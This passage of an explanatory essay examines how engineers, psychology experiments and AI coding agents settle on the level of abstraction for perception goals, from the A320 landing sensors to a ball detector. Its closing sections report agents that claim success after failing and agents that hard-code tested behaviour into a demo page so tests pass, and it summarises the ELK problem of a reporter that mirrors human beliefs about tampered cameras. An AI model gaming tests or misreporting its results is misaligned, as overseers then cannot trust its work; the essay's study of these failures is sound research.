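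The extra speed mattered because the wings were still carrying most of the weight. Leyman's *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) models the landing, partly with estimated parameters. At 149 knots, it puts the lift at 49.5 tonnes, which left only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, while the two shock absorbers together needed 12.6. Leyman estimates that even a wings-level landing would have delayed the braking sequence by about four seconds. The spoilers would have pushed the aircraft down onto its wheels, but they could not deploy until the wheels were already carrying enough weight.

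The wet runway did break the textbook assumption about the wheels, which mattered for the brakes and for the spoilers' alternative condition. Leyman calculates that without aquaplaning the aircraft would have stopped after about 2,350 metres. That figure is probably too optimistic, because he assumes that one fast-turning main wheel would have been enough to release both the spoilers and the reversers. According to the official report, the spoilers needed wheel speed from both main gears, and wheel speed could not release the reversers at all, which stayed locked because the landing gear was too lightly loaded.

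The pilots also relied on a proxy. The Commission concluded that the bounce of the right gear gave them the false impression that both gears were down. They could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers, and the Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. It attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, since the pilots could have abandoned the landing, and added that the aircraft's design had limited their ability to brake.

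O'Reilly's *Safety requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, concludes that "the software worked, but the system failed". According to the extract, the inquiry found that the software met its specification. The Commission's report contains no such explicit finding, although it describes a serviceable aircraft whose devices responded to the programmed conditions. Part of the difficulty may have been how people described those conditions. Rewriting the flight manual's account of the A320's brakes in a formal notation helped Ladkin identify ambiguities and omissions.

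The accident also shows why equivalence is a strong assumption. It means that the condition is true whenever the aircraft is on the runway, and that the aircraft is on the runway whenever the condition is true. Requiring both shock absorbers to compress makes the second claim more likely to hold, which helps prevent reverse thrust in the air, but it makes the first less likely to hold. Designing a ball detector involves the same trade-off, since a strict colour rule misses balls and a loose one reports other green things.

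### The chain for the ball

The table shows how a statement about a position p on the warehouse floor becomes one about a group of pixels, for a detector that looks for the largest green patch in an image. The first statement is "the ball to be fetched is at p", and each row replaces the previous statement with one closer to the camera's data.

| Replacement statement | Assumption | What breaks it |
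|---|---|---|
| A green ball is at p | The ball to be fetched is green, and no other ball is | A red replacement ball |
| The largest green thing in view is at p | The ball is visible, and nothing else green looks as large | A green jacket, the artificial grass |
| The largest area of light in the chosen colour range comes from p | Lighting keeps green things inside the range and other things outside it | A deep shadow, a coloured lamp |
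| This connected region of green pixels is the image of the ball | The camera reproduces colours faithfully, and whatever surrounds the ball in the image is not green | Grass under or behind the ball |

The grass breaks two of these assumptions, and fixing one does not fix the other. Suppose a programmer adds a check that the patch is round. The detector can now ignore a green jacket on the other side of the room and look for a smaller, rounder patch. But when the ball lies on the grass, the ball and the grass form a single irregular patch, and the check rejects both. Without the check, a program that judges distance by the size of the patch would place the ball much too close.

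The links also differ in who is responsible for them. A camera manufacturer can guarantee a certain colour accuracy, and the programmer can adjust the colour range to suit the warehouse's lamps. But nobody is responsible for the background unless someone agrees to control what else is in the room, just as nobody was responsible for keeping an aircraft's wheels turning on a wet runway.

The general rule follows from the logic of the chain. Let S₀ be the statement about the ball and Sₙ the statement about pixels, and let each assumption Aₖ guarantee that Sₖ₋₁ ⇔ Sₖ. Then

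A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⊨ (S₀ ⇔ Sₙ)

The proxy is guaranteed to match its target only in situations where all the assumptions hold. Each further step adds an assumption, which can shrink that set of situations but never enlarge it. If each of four assumptions holds in 98% of camera frames, all four hold in between 92% and 98% of them, depending on how much the failures overlap. Those percentages apply to a particular mix of frames, and the share in which all four hold is close to zero among frames where the ball lies on the grass.

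A detector can still be right by luck outside the guaranteed set. If someone drops a green jacket over a red ball, the robot will walk to the correct place even though the ball is not green. A test that records only whether the robot arrived would count this as a success.

Counting links is a poor way to compare designs, because some assumptions are much safer than others. A shorter description still needs a chain, since even a detector of balls in general depends on light and pixels. Builders can also change what the software can observe. Easterbrook notes that a lift could have sensors for people waiting at each floor, which would turn a private fact about the building into one shared with the machine. A depth sensor would do something similar for the robot, since a ball stands above the grass whatever its colour. The builder would then have to assume that nothing else of that size and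 shape is on the floor.

### The pointers problem

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call a more general version of this gap the pointers problem. John Wentworth described it in a 2020 essay, *The Pointers Problem*. People value things in the world, such as the ball being back on the grass, while a system's data are sensor readings. Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables, which are quantities that people infer using their model of the world rather than observe directly. An AI system with a different model may have no variables that correspond to them, so it is unclear what its objective should refer to. Rewarding the readings themselves is risky with a capable system. For example, a robot scored on green pixels near its base could get full marks by covering the camera with a green cloth.

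Wentworth himself has developed one hopeful reply, which is that the physical world favours certain abstractions, so different minds that learn to predict it would arrive at similar concepts. A system trained on enough images might then already represent something close to "ball". The remaining task would be to find that representation and connect the objective to it.

The main example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. A thief might tamper with the cameras so well that no viewer would notice the theft, even though the system's internal model represented it. The researchers ask how to train an honest "reporter", one that answers questions from what the model represents. This is difficult because a reporter that merely predicts what a human viewer would believe gives the same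 answers in every case that people can label correctly. They consider several training strategies that might favour the honest reporter, and describe how training could still produce the other one.

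## How do people settle on a level?

A goal model can record the chain of assumptions that connects a ball to a group of pixels, but a team still has to choose which statement to work from. Evidence on that choice comes from interviews with engineers who build perception systems for cars, and from psychology experiments on how people name objects, respond to requirements and generalise from examples.

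### What car engineers report

A car's perception system has to recognise pedestrians, other vehicles and lane markings, and its mistakes can kill people. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) found that the people who build these systems have trouble starting with precise requirements. Between December 2021 and April 2022, the researchers held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, in jobs ranging from data annotation to compliance. One participant ruled out starting with requirements and breaking them down step by step, because it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements".

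About 90% of the participants talked about breaking requirements down. This traditional approach still works for high-level requirements. One participant described starting from a limit on collisions, such as one in a billion hours, then sketching the system's functions and dividing the requirement among them. The approach is harder to apply to learned components. An engineer can often estimate how accurate a function must be, but cannot turn that figure into instructions for the people who draw boxes on training images without knowing how the software will use the boxes. The requirement also passes through several teams, and one participant said "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". The person who decides what the label "pedestrian" covers may therefore never have spoken to the person who knows why the car needs to detect pedestrians.

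The engineers relied heavily on operational design domains and scenarios. An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system should work, such as types of road and weather. A scenario is a more specific situation within those conditions. Engineers can sort their camera data by condition and, if they find too few images of snow or darkness, collect more. Some participants began with rough requirements and refined them after watching how the system behaved in simulation or on the road. Their level of abstraction emerged from the cases they tested, so they didn't have to choose it at the outset.

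An operational design domain for the ball-fetching robot would have had to describe the floor, which might have prompted someone to test the ball on artificial grass. But that description would also have needed a level of abstraction. "Indoors, on a flat floor" includes artificial grass without mentioning it. One participant raised the same difficulty about child pedestrians, asking how a team could know it had covered enough variety of children, and whether it should divide the cases by the child's size in the image, the surroundings or something else.

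Teams face a similar choice when they define labels. Annotators at one company had to mark whether each vehicle was in the car's own lane, which is unclear while the car is changing lanes. Another participant's team specified many classes because it could not predict which ones it would later want to combine. This is a sensible way to postpone the decision, since a program can quickly merge "van" and "lorry" into "vehicle", while splitting "vehicle" requires someone to look at the images again.

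The participants were describing their own work, and the researchers recruited them through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through personal contacts. A longer article by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, uses the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. Jakobsson and Rohacova's master's thesis (2024), *Requirement representation for safety-critical and fairness aware automotive perception systems*, comes closer to being independent. It draws on ten interviews with people from a carmaker, its suppliers and research institutes, though one of its supervisors co-wrote the earlier study. These interviewees also used operational design domains to limit the problem, and each company broke requirements down in its own way.

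One interviewee's company translated the broad category "person" into a measurable proxy, a minimum and maximum size, chosen with children and wheelchair users in mind. The thesis also reports that a carmaker may withhold context from a supplier unless the supplier critically needs it. Such a supplier has little chance to ask "why?" about a requirement, as goal modelling recommends, and must guess the intended level from the wording and the examples. Only three interviewees replied to a survey meant to check the thesis's findings.

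In 2026, Alrajeh and colleagues also reached a workable level by trial and error, although in their case the available labels were the main constraint. The two car-industry studies predate SAM 3, which lets a team change the target by typing a different phrase. Trying several levels now takes less work, at least for teams that can use such a model.

### The level people name first

Most people who saw the robot's target on the warehouse floor would probably call it a ball, rather than a toy or a green beach ball. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that such preferences reflect how features cluster in the world. They called the preferred level the basic level, which is the most inclusive level at which the members of a category still share many features. Chairs look alike and people sit on them in much the same way, whereas pieces of furniture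 share few features. Kitchen chairs share many features, but most of these also belong to other chairs.

The researchers expressed this idea in terms of cue validity. The validity of a cue *x* for a category *y* is P(*y* | *x*), the probability that something with feature *x* belongs to category *y*. A category's validity is the sum of the validities of all its features, so it can exceed 1. This total is highest at the basic level. Broader categories score lower because their members share few features, and narrower ones score lower because their features also occur in neighbouring categories.

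A cue's validity depends on the surroundings. Greenness is a perfect cue for the ball in a room where nothing else is green, so someone who judges the cue only there will overrate it.

Rosch and colleagues tested their idea in twelve experiments. In the first, 200 students listed the attributes of common objects. The 90 object names came from nine hierarchies, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. Each student saw nine names from a single level, and the researchers kept only the attributes that at least six students listed. Three further experiments tested how similarly people move when using the objects, how much the objects' outlines overlap, and whether people can recognise an outline averaged over several members of a category. On all four measures, the basic level was the most inclusive one at which members of a category were alike. The other eight experiments explored the consequences.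 For instance, when people perceived an object, they categorised it at the basic level first, and children learned basic-level names earliest.

These findings suggest that "find the ball" is a natural way to first state the objective, and a fairly good one for a detector, because things that share a basic-level name tend to have similar shapes. But "ball" is only presumed to be a basic-level category, because the researchers considered toys as one of thirteen candidate hierarchies and did not include them in the nine they used.

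If people favour the basic level, it is unclear why the Claude team's detector targeted the more specific "green ball". People may have said "the green ball" in conversation because it was the shortest phrase that distinguished the team's ball from the other team's, and the phrase then became the detector's target. Expertise may also explain the choice. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts used more specific names as often as basic-level ones in their own field, and categorised objects just as quickly at the more specific level. Similarly, a person who works with images every day might find a range of hues as natural a target as a ball. Anthropic's account doesn't show which explanation, if either, is right.

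### Keeping a level that is already there

Designers may treat a written requirement as fixed even when its writer was only guessing. Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014), in *Requirements fixation*, tested whether the word "requirements" contributes to this. They randomly divided 42 participants into two groups and gave both the same list of desired features for a piece of software. They called the features "requirements" for one group and "ideas" for the other. The "requirements" group produced significantly less original designs.

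In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) reanalysed these designs and ran a second experiment with 34 new participants. In both experiments, postgraduate students had an hour to sketch a health and fitness app from a list of 25 features. The features were worded either as requirements, such as "The system shall measure calorie intake", or as ideas, with "might" instead of "shall". In the second experiment, the requirements were also sorted into five priority levels. Two judges rated the anonymised designs for originality and practicality on a scale from 1 to 5.

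| Experiment | Wording of the list | Mean originality | Mean practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (42 participants) | Ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| First (42 participants) | Requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Second (34 participants) | Ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Second (34 participants) | Prioritised requirements | 2.06 | 3.12 |

A small change of wording made the designs less original but more practical, which the judges took to mean straightforward and suited to actual use. A team with one day to get a robot to fetch a ball might accept that trade. Mohanani and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to mission-critical systems, where the constraints are often real. Neither score measures whether a design would still work in new surroundings, so the experiments do not show that "shall" leads to brittle software.

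*How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues, 2021) reports a later study that looked more directly at whether designers question the requirements they receive. The researchers gave the prioritised "shall" list to 21 pairs of designers, nine professional and twelve student, and analysed their conversations. Many of the requirements were deliberately inconsistent, ill-considered or too complicated. The pairs accepted a requirement without discussion 178 times and questioned one only four times. Only one pair mentioned needing to consult the client. Participants who had worked in development for longer showed more signs of fixation, with a correlation of 0.53.

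The study had no comparison group given a list of ideas, so it cannot show that the wording caused this deference. The task also imitated an outsourced project in which designers have little access to the client, so questioning a requirement takes time and is unlikely to produce an answer. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that a builder asked to "detect the green ball" will ask whether "green" matters.

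The use of colour in Project Fetch probably did not come from a written requirement, so another finding from the study of 21 pairs may be more relevant. Thirteen of the pairs rejected ideas that departed from their own first design. A team that saw a colour detector work once could become attached to it in the same way, even if nobody had told the team to use colour.

### Generalising from a few examples

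People also infer an objective from examples, especially when nobody has explained its purpose. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) studied a simple version of this problem in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. Suppose someone points to a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. If they then call three more Dalmatians feps, all three meanings are still possible, but "Dalmatian" seems much more likely. If "fep" meant dog, it would be a strange coincidence for all four examples to be Dalmatians.

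The researchers formalised this intuition with Bayes' rule. The probability of a hypothesis *h* about the word's meaning, given the examples *X*, is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood:

p(*h* | *X*) ∝ p(*X* | *h*) p(*h*)

The prior, p(*h*), represents how plausible the meaning was before any examples. The likelihood, p(*X* | *h*), is the probability of drawing those examples if the hypothesis is true. If a word applies to |*h*| objects and someone draws *n* examples from them at random, replacing each one before drawing the next, then

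p(*X* | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

as long as every example fits the hypothesis. If any example does not fit, the likelihood is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. A narrow hypothesis spreads its probability over fewer objects, so it gains on a broader one with each example that fits both.

In one experiment, 22 adults saw photographs of one or three objects with an invented name, then picked the other objects they thought had that name from 24 more photographs. The objects were animals, vegetables and vehicles. One example might be a green pepper, and three might be all green peppers, peppers of different colours or different vegetables. After one example, participants extended the name to 76% of the other objects in the same basic-level category, such as peppers of other colours. The figure was 16% after three examples of the same narrow kind and 91% after three that varied within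 the basic-level category. These percentages are averages over all three types of object, so they do not isolate the effect of colour.

The same calculation works for the beach ball, using invented numbers. Suppose there are 100 beach balls, 20 of them green, and a builder initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the client wants any beach ball and a 10% chance that the client wants only green ones. The builder then sees one green ball. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.9 × 1/100 = 0.009 for "beach ball" and 0.1 × 1/20 = 0.005 for "green beach ball". The probability that the client wants any beach ball therefore falls from 90% to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.005), or about 64%. The table continues the calculation for further green balls.

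| Green balls seen | Likelihood under "beach ball" | Likelihood under "green beach ball" | Probability of "beach ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/100 | 1/20 | 64% |
| 2 | 1/10,000 | 1/400 | 26% |
| 3 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/8,000 | 7% |

Three examples are enough to move a builder from strongly favouring the broad reading to strongly favouring the narrow one. If even one of the examples were a red ball, the builder would favour the broad reading instead, because the likelihood of "green beach ball" would be zero.

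### A hundred photographs of one ball

The size principle assumes that the examples are independent. A hundred photographs of the same ball are only one example of what the client wants, even if the angle and lighting vary. With the invented numbers, the probability of "beach ball" should therefore stay at 64%. A builder who treated the photographs as a hundred independent examples would calculate odds of about 10⁶⁹ to 1 in favour of "green beach ball".

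Young children seem to avoid this mistake. In another of Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, 36 three- and four-year-olds heard an invented name three times, either for the same object each time or once for each of three similar objects. The first group extended the name to 40% of the other objects in the same basic-level category, and the second group to only 6%. Both groups heard the name equally often, so the children were responding to the number of different objects.

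Participants could see that the experimenter was picking up the same object again. An engineer who has handled the team's only ball also knows that the images all show the same one, but an annotator who receives a folder of cropped images may not be able to tell whether they show one ball or fifty identical ones. A record of how many balls the photographer used would let the annotator count the examples correctly.

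How someone selects the examples also matters. The size principle assumes that they are a random sample of the things the word covers. Xu and Tenenbaum describe a separate study in which an experimenter named one object and asked the learner to find two more with the same name. Children got a sticker if both were right. Learners cautiously chose similar objects. Their choices were correct, but both children and adults still interpreted the name broadly. When the experimenter chose three similar objects instead, learners interpreted the name narrowly. This makes sense, because a learner's own cautious choices give little evidence of how far the name extends.

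The choice of ball in Project Fetch resembles the learner's choices more than the experimenter's. Because Anthropic chose its colour arbitrarily, the ball would presumably have been green whether the objective was to fetch any beach ball or only a green one. The example is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so in the invented calculation the probability of "beach ball" should stay at its starting value of 90%, however many times the team photographs the ball.

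### From the laboratory to the workshop

Participants in these experiments had only examples from which to learn an invented word, while an engineer writing a perception requirement can often ask the client, read a contract or watch the system fail. Misunderstanding "fep" is also harmless, whereas a team that defines "pedestrian" too narrowly could endanger someone. The experiments probably apply best to annotators and suppliers who receive examples without much explanation, and least well to a small team with direct access to the client.

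The size principle also explains only part of what probably went wrong with the ball. It shows how a person who sees several green balls might think that the client wants a green one. But it does not favour "anything green", which is roughly what a simple colour detector looks for. If the imaginary world contains 1,000 green things and only 20 of them are green beach balls, each additional green ball makes "green thing" 50 times less likely relative to "green beach ball". A builder who reasoned this way would still want a detector that recognises balls. The builder more likely went from a green ball to green pixels because a colour rule is convenient.

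The fixation studies are closer to engineering because they involved people with software experience designing a product. But a client can look at an app sketch based on a bad requirement and reject it, while a detector built to a bad requirement can perform perfectly in every demonstration until the background changes. The interviews with car engineers are about the right kind of system, but they describe large organisations that spend years on a product and have strong reasons to look for rare cases.

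A more direct test would be to give several teams the same request to detect a beach ball, then compare the detectors they wrote. Half the teams would receive balls in one colour, and the other half would receive balls in several colours. None of the studies above did this, so their findings apply to perception requirements only by inference from related tasks.

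## How do AI agents settle on a level when they write perception code?

Engineers can now give a perception task to a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. An agent asked to find a green ball has to decide whether its program should look for balls, green balls or green pixels. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined this decision by running more than a thousand finished programs on pictures the agents had never seen.

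### Measuring the image or hard-coding the answer

The study compared coding agents with video-generation models on visual puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a picture and a written instruction, such as to draw a red ring around the second-largest circle, and the answer is a short video of the instruction being carried out. A video model generates the frames directly, while a coding agent writes a program that draws them. The benchmark has 500 puzzles, five for each of 100 kinds of task. An automatic evaluator compares each video with the known solution and scores it from 0 to 1.

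Three agents built on closed models, which their developers do not release for others to run, attempted every puzzle once, with a limit of 30 minutes. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, averaged 0.923, compared with 0.894 for Claude Code, running Claude Fable 5.1, and 0.893 for Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best video model averaged 0.670.

These scores don't show how a program arrives at its answer, so Luo and colleagues ran each of the 1,385 programs that had solved its original puzzle on a different puzzle of the same kind. They called a program "depictive" if its answer followed the new picture, because such a program measures the pixels each time it runs. They called it "propositional" if it drew the old answer again, because the agent had worked out that answer beforehand and written it into the code, for example as a set of coordinates. (The names come from a debate in psychology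 about whether mental images resemble pictures or sentences.) Some programs fell in between because they transferred only part of their answer or drew a new answer that was wrong.

The share of depictive programs depended on the type of task. It was 67% for perception tasks, which mostly involve locating and measuring things, 45% for tasks that involve transforming objects, 33% for tasks that require inferring an abstract rule, and 27% for tasks that require outside knowledge. Luo and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily express locating and measuring as operations on pixels. When it has to infer a rule or apply knowledge, it more often does so while working on the puzzle and puts only the conclusion in the program.

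Many programs fell between depictive and propositional, so a program that was not depictive had not necessarily hard-coded its answer. Of the programs for knowledge tasks, 28% were propositional and 45% were in between. For transformation tasks, 6% were propositional and 49% were in between.

The agents also differed. Claude Code's programs were depictive 61% of the time, compared with 35% for Codex's. Codex usually looked at the picture, took a few measurements and started writing. It made a median of three tool calls before its first draft, compared with seven for Claude Code and 19 for Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI opened the picture on only 10 of the 500 puzzles and otherwise used scripts to read pixel values. Even so, 17% of its programs were propositional, because it copied numbers from those scripts into the final program. The comparison cannot separate the effect of each model from that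 of the software around it.

Depictive programs did not score better. Codex scored highest of the three on abstraction tasks, at 0.964, although only 24% of its programs for those tasks were depictive.

### Two programs with the same score

One puzzle shows three orange circles of increasing size in a row, followed by an empty space and four candidates to fill it. Claude Code's program finds the coloured regions and measures the circles, which are 21, 39 and 57 pixels wide. It calculates the constant difference of 18 pixels, predicts that the next circle will be 75 pixels wide, and checks each candidate's colour, shape and size.

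Codex identified the right candidate while working on the puzzle. Its program contains only fixed coordinates and drawing commands that highlight that candidate. Both programs give the correct answer and receive the same score. On a similar puzzle, however, Codex's program would highlight the same position regardless of what was there.

The two programs represent different levels of abstraction. The table lists them with other rules that would also pick the right candidate in this picture.

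| Rule | Other pictures in which it works |
|---|---|
| Highlight the candidate that continues the pattern | Any regular sequence, including one that doubles or alternates |
| Highlight the candidate with the right colour and shape whose width continues the constant difference (Claude Code) | Rows in which the width changes by a constant amount |
| Highlight the circle that is 75 pixels wide | Rows in which the next circle happens to be that size |
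| Highlight the area at these coordinates (Codex) | Pictures with the right candidate in the same place |

An agent can describe its answer at a different level of abstraction from its program. In the puzzle about the second-largest circle, Codex described the answer as "the medium-sized circle at the lower right", which is true only of that picture. But its program selects pixels with strong colour, groups them into connected regions, sorts the regions by area and draws a ring around the second-largest. When Luo and colleagues ran the program on a picture with four circles instead of three, and with different sizes, colours and positions, it again got full marks, although a comment in the code still referred to three circles. Someone who read only the agent's message would have underestimated how general the program was.

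Looking at the output doesn't show the code's level of abstraction either. Claude Code inspected its own rendered output on 94.0% of puzzles and Codex on 13.8%. These inspections could catch a ring in the wrong place, but a hard-coded ring in the right place looks the same as a calculated one.

### What the re-execution test can detect

A program that searches for green pixels would count as depictive. It measures each new image, so it would find the Claude team's ball wherever the ball lay on a bare floor. Re-running a program on a second picture shows that it relies on a feature only if that feature differs between the two pictures. Showing that this program relies on the ball's colour or background would require a picture with a red ball or a green floor.

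Codex's program for the second-largest circle, for example, does not look for a particular hue, so it is more general than the tutorial's colour range for a green ball. But it still assumes that the circles are more strongly coloured than their surroundings. That assumption is safe in the benchmark, whose computer-generated pictures have flat colours and exact shapes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' methods may not transfer to real scenes, where objects have texture, partly hide one another and appear in changing light. If the circles lay on a vivid green mat, Codex's program would probably treat the mat as one of them.

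The depictive share also overstates how many programs would work on a new picture, because it includes programs that crashed while measuring one. All 15 programs for the second-largest circle counted as depictive, but only 12 got full marks on the second picture, and the other three crashed. A crash is still a failure for someone who wants a reliable detector, though it is easier to notice than a ring around the wrong circle.

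Nobody told the agents to write a program that worked on more than one picture. Each agent received a single puzzle and had to produce a video that solved it, so hard-coding the answer met the specification. The agents had no one to ask whether anyone would reuse the program, and hard-coding may have been the sensible choice if nobody would run it again. The results show what agents do when generality is optional, and an explicit request for a reusable detector might have produced different shares.

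An agent programming a robot could not hard-code the ball's position in the image, because it changes whenever the robot moves. The program would have to measure something in each frame. The study is good evidence that current agents often write such programs, especially for perception tasks, but it does not show whether they would measure greenness, roundness or something else.

### Relying on an arbitrary feature

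*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at which features models use. It tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the model has to infer the rule, state it in words and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and the designers intended a particular rule for each one.

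The researchers sorted the stated rules into three groups: those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted all the demonstrations in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the demonstrations. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was instead to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. That rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The numbers only encoded colours as text, so they were incidental to the puzzle, as green was to fetching the ball.

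An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the model had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 found the colours that occurred least often and returned the one with the second-lowest number. This happened to be the middle colour, so scoring only the answer would have counted it as a success.

When the puzzles were in text form, o3 solved 77.1% of them at its medium reasoning setting without extra tools, compared with 73.0% for people who saw the grids as pictures. But the best models captured the intended concept considerably less often than people did. When the models received pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% if it could write and run Python code, yet a substantial share of the models' rules still captured the intended concept. A wrong answer in the picture version therefore didn't necessarily mean that the model had chosen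 the wrong level of abstraction, since it may instead have misread the grid or applied the rule incorrectly.

The rules are imperfect evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, although they matched the models' own answers in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. The human rules used for comparison come only from puzzles that people solved. Newer models may rely less on arbitrary features, and the models tested were explaining puzzles, not writing detectors. Still, the study shows that a model can base a rule on an incidental feature when the examples allow it. People face the same ambiguity, which the size principle only partly resolves.

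### Agents programming robots

In 2026, Anthropic repeated most of Project Fetch with Claude Opus 4.7 working without human teammates. A researcher connected a laptop to the robot, entered the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to move on. Over three trials, Claude took an average of 12 minutes and 7 seconds to complete five tasks, including detecting the beach ball, compared with 264 minutes for the original Claude team. Claude was at least ten times as fast on every task that either human team had completed.

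Claude chose an outdated object detection algorithm by default. It worked around the algorithm's shortcomings and built an effective detector, but Anthropic thinks the choice probably explains why one ball-detection trial took much longer than the others. The choice looks like a habit from training, since a comparison of current algorithms would presumably have favoured a newer one. It was a poor choice of method but not necessarily of level, because an old algorithm can look for balls of any colour and a new one can learn to look only for green ones.

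Anthropic does not name the algorithm, give the ball's colour or say whether anyone tested the detector with the ball on the artificial grass. The fast detection times therefore do not show whether Claude avoided the original team's mistake. Claude also tried to fetch the ball, and moved the robot behind it to knock it back to the starting point. The grass may have been in the camera's view then, but Anthropic attributes the failed attempt to poor control of the ball and does not mention any trouble seeing it.

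Comsysto Reply's *Post-Qualification Contribution* describes in more detail how a vision program changed during development. Two people from this software company entered a competition in which a simulated robot arm had to plug fibre-optic connectors into ports on a board. The board's position and the arrangement of its parts varied between runs. Over six weeks, they used coding agents to write a controller made of explicit rules instead of training a model, and they finished 65th of 160.

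The first working versions used colour to find the connectors and ports in the camera image. This was enough for a baseline, but not once varied layouts and the difficulty of the final insertion became the main causes of failure. The team then moved towards geometry. Later versions detected the board's outline, corrected the image for perspective, and searched for edges and openings with the right size and spacing. The board's design fixes the spacing between two ports, which stays the same when the board moves, so spacing is a more dependable guide than colour, which can look different when the view changes.

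In the Comsysto Reply case, a team using coding agents moved from a simple visual cue, colour, to a more structural description after more varied scenes exposed the limits of the early version. Comsysto Reply does not report exactly how the colour rules failed, or whether the agent or the humans suggested starting with colour, so the case isn't evidence that agents prefer colour.

The team reports that the agent used extra information well but did not reliably notice that "its world model was under-specified" and look for what was missing. The humans repeatedly had to supply details of the simulator, the camera's frame of reference and the shapes of the robot and connectors. The agent was also better at improving an approach than at deciding whether to abandon it. An agent with this weakness might respond to the artificial grass by adjusting the range of greens when it should be asking whether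 to use colour at all. But this is one team's recollection, which an agent helped to write up from the project's records, and there was no comparison with a team that worked without agents.

People can also settle part of the question before an agent starts. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes a test called Drone-Bench, in which the overall goal is for a drone to find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI agents, divided this goal into five subtasks:

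- Reconstruct: turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles.
- Localise: work out the drone's position on the map from its camera view.
- Navigate: plan a path between rooms and fly along it.
- Detect: find the person in the video, using a photograph of their face.
- Follow: keep the person in the centre of the image at a steady distance.

The project's report describes the subtasks as all necessary and together "likely to be sufficient", a cautious version of a complete AND-refinement. Andon Labs wrote an algorithm for each subtask with the help of coding agents and combined them in a successful flight, which shows that the five subtasks can be sufficient in one office.

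It is less clear whether all the subtasks are necessary. In an online discussion, a commenter called the sequence overstructured, since a person looking for someone would start walking without first mapping the building. Andon Labs replied that the alternative was for the model to choose each small movement, which models did very badly and which made the drone too slow to follow anyone. That is a good practical reason for the split, but it makes the map necessary only to one design, not to the goal. Similarly, the detection subtask specifies a detector based on a face, although the person being followed may turn away. Andon Labs has already made some of the decisions about level, so an agent that receives these subtasks has fewer left to make.

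### Meeting the request or passing the check

Research on other software offers more evidence about whether agents do what a person wants or only what is easy to check. None of the studies below involves cameras, so their relevance to perception code is an inference.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) states the problem in terms close to Zave and Jackson's. Let S be the specification, P the agent's program and T a set of tests. The program is correct if P ⊨ S, meaning that it satisfies the specification in every case. But an agent that stops when the tests pass may deliver any program in the set

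{P | acc_T(P)}

where acc_T(P) means that P passes every test in T. This set is far larger than the set of correct programs, because the tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs. For a ball detector tested only on bare concrete, it includes the green-pixel detector.

An agent may choose a bad proxy even when it has access to the property it needs. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) asked agents running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to carry out tasks in a fictional company's business software. One policy was to order only from American vendors. The database recorded each vendor's country, but an agent wrote code that accepted vendors whose names contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst".

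The study covered 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on ten easy ones, but both models did worse as the number of decisions and constraints increased. The agents almost always reported success, even when they had failed. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that this is because the software gives much clearer feedback about code than about business decisions. A misspelled field name causes an immediate error, whereas an order from the wrong country goes through without one. Perception code has the same imbalance, since it can run without errors and still put its box around the wrong object. However, the vendor rule is a single example, and Ivanov and colleagues do not report how often the agents wrote rules like it.

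Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, measured how access to tests changes what agents deliver. They asked two agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive web table in a different programming framework, as a library that other programs could reuse. The researchers ran 222 tests of the table's behaviour, such as sorting and resizing columns, on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

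In six runs without access to the tests, the agents produced real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In another 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not read the test code. In eleven of those runs, the agents used the tests and passed 221 or 222. But in seven of the eleven, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page. The matching parts of the library were unused or missing, and one run produced no library.

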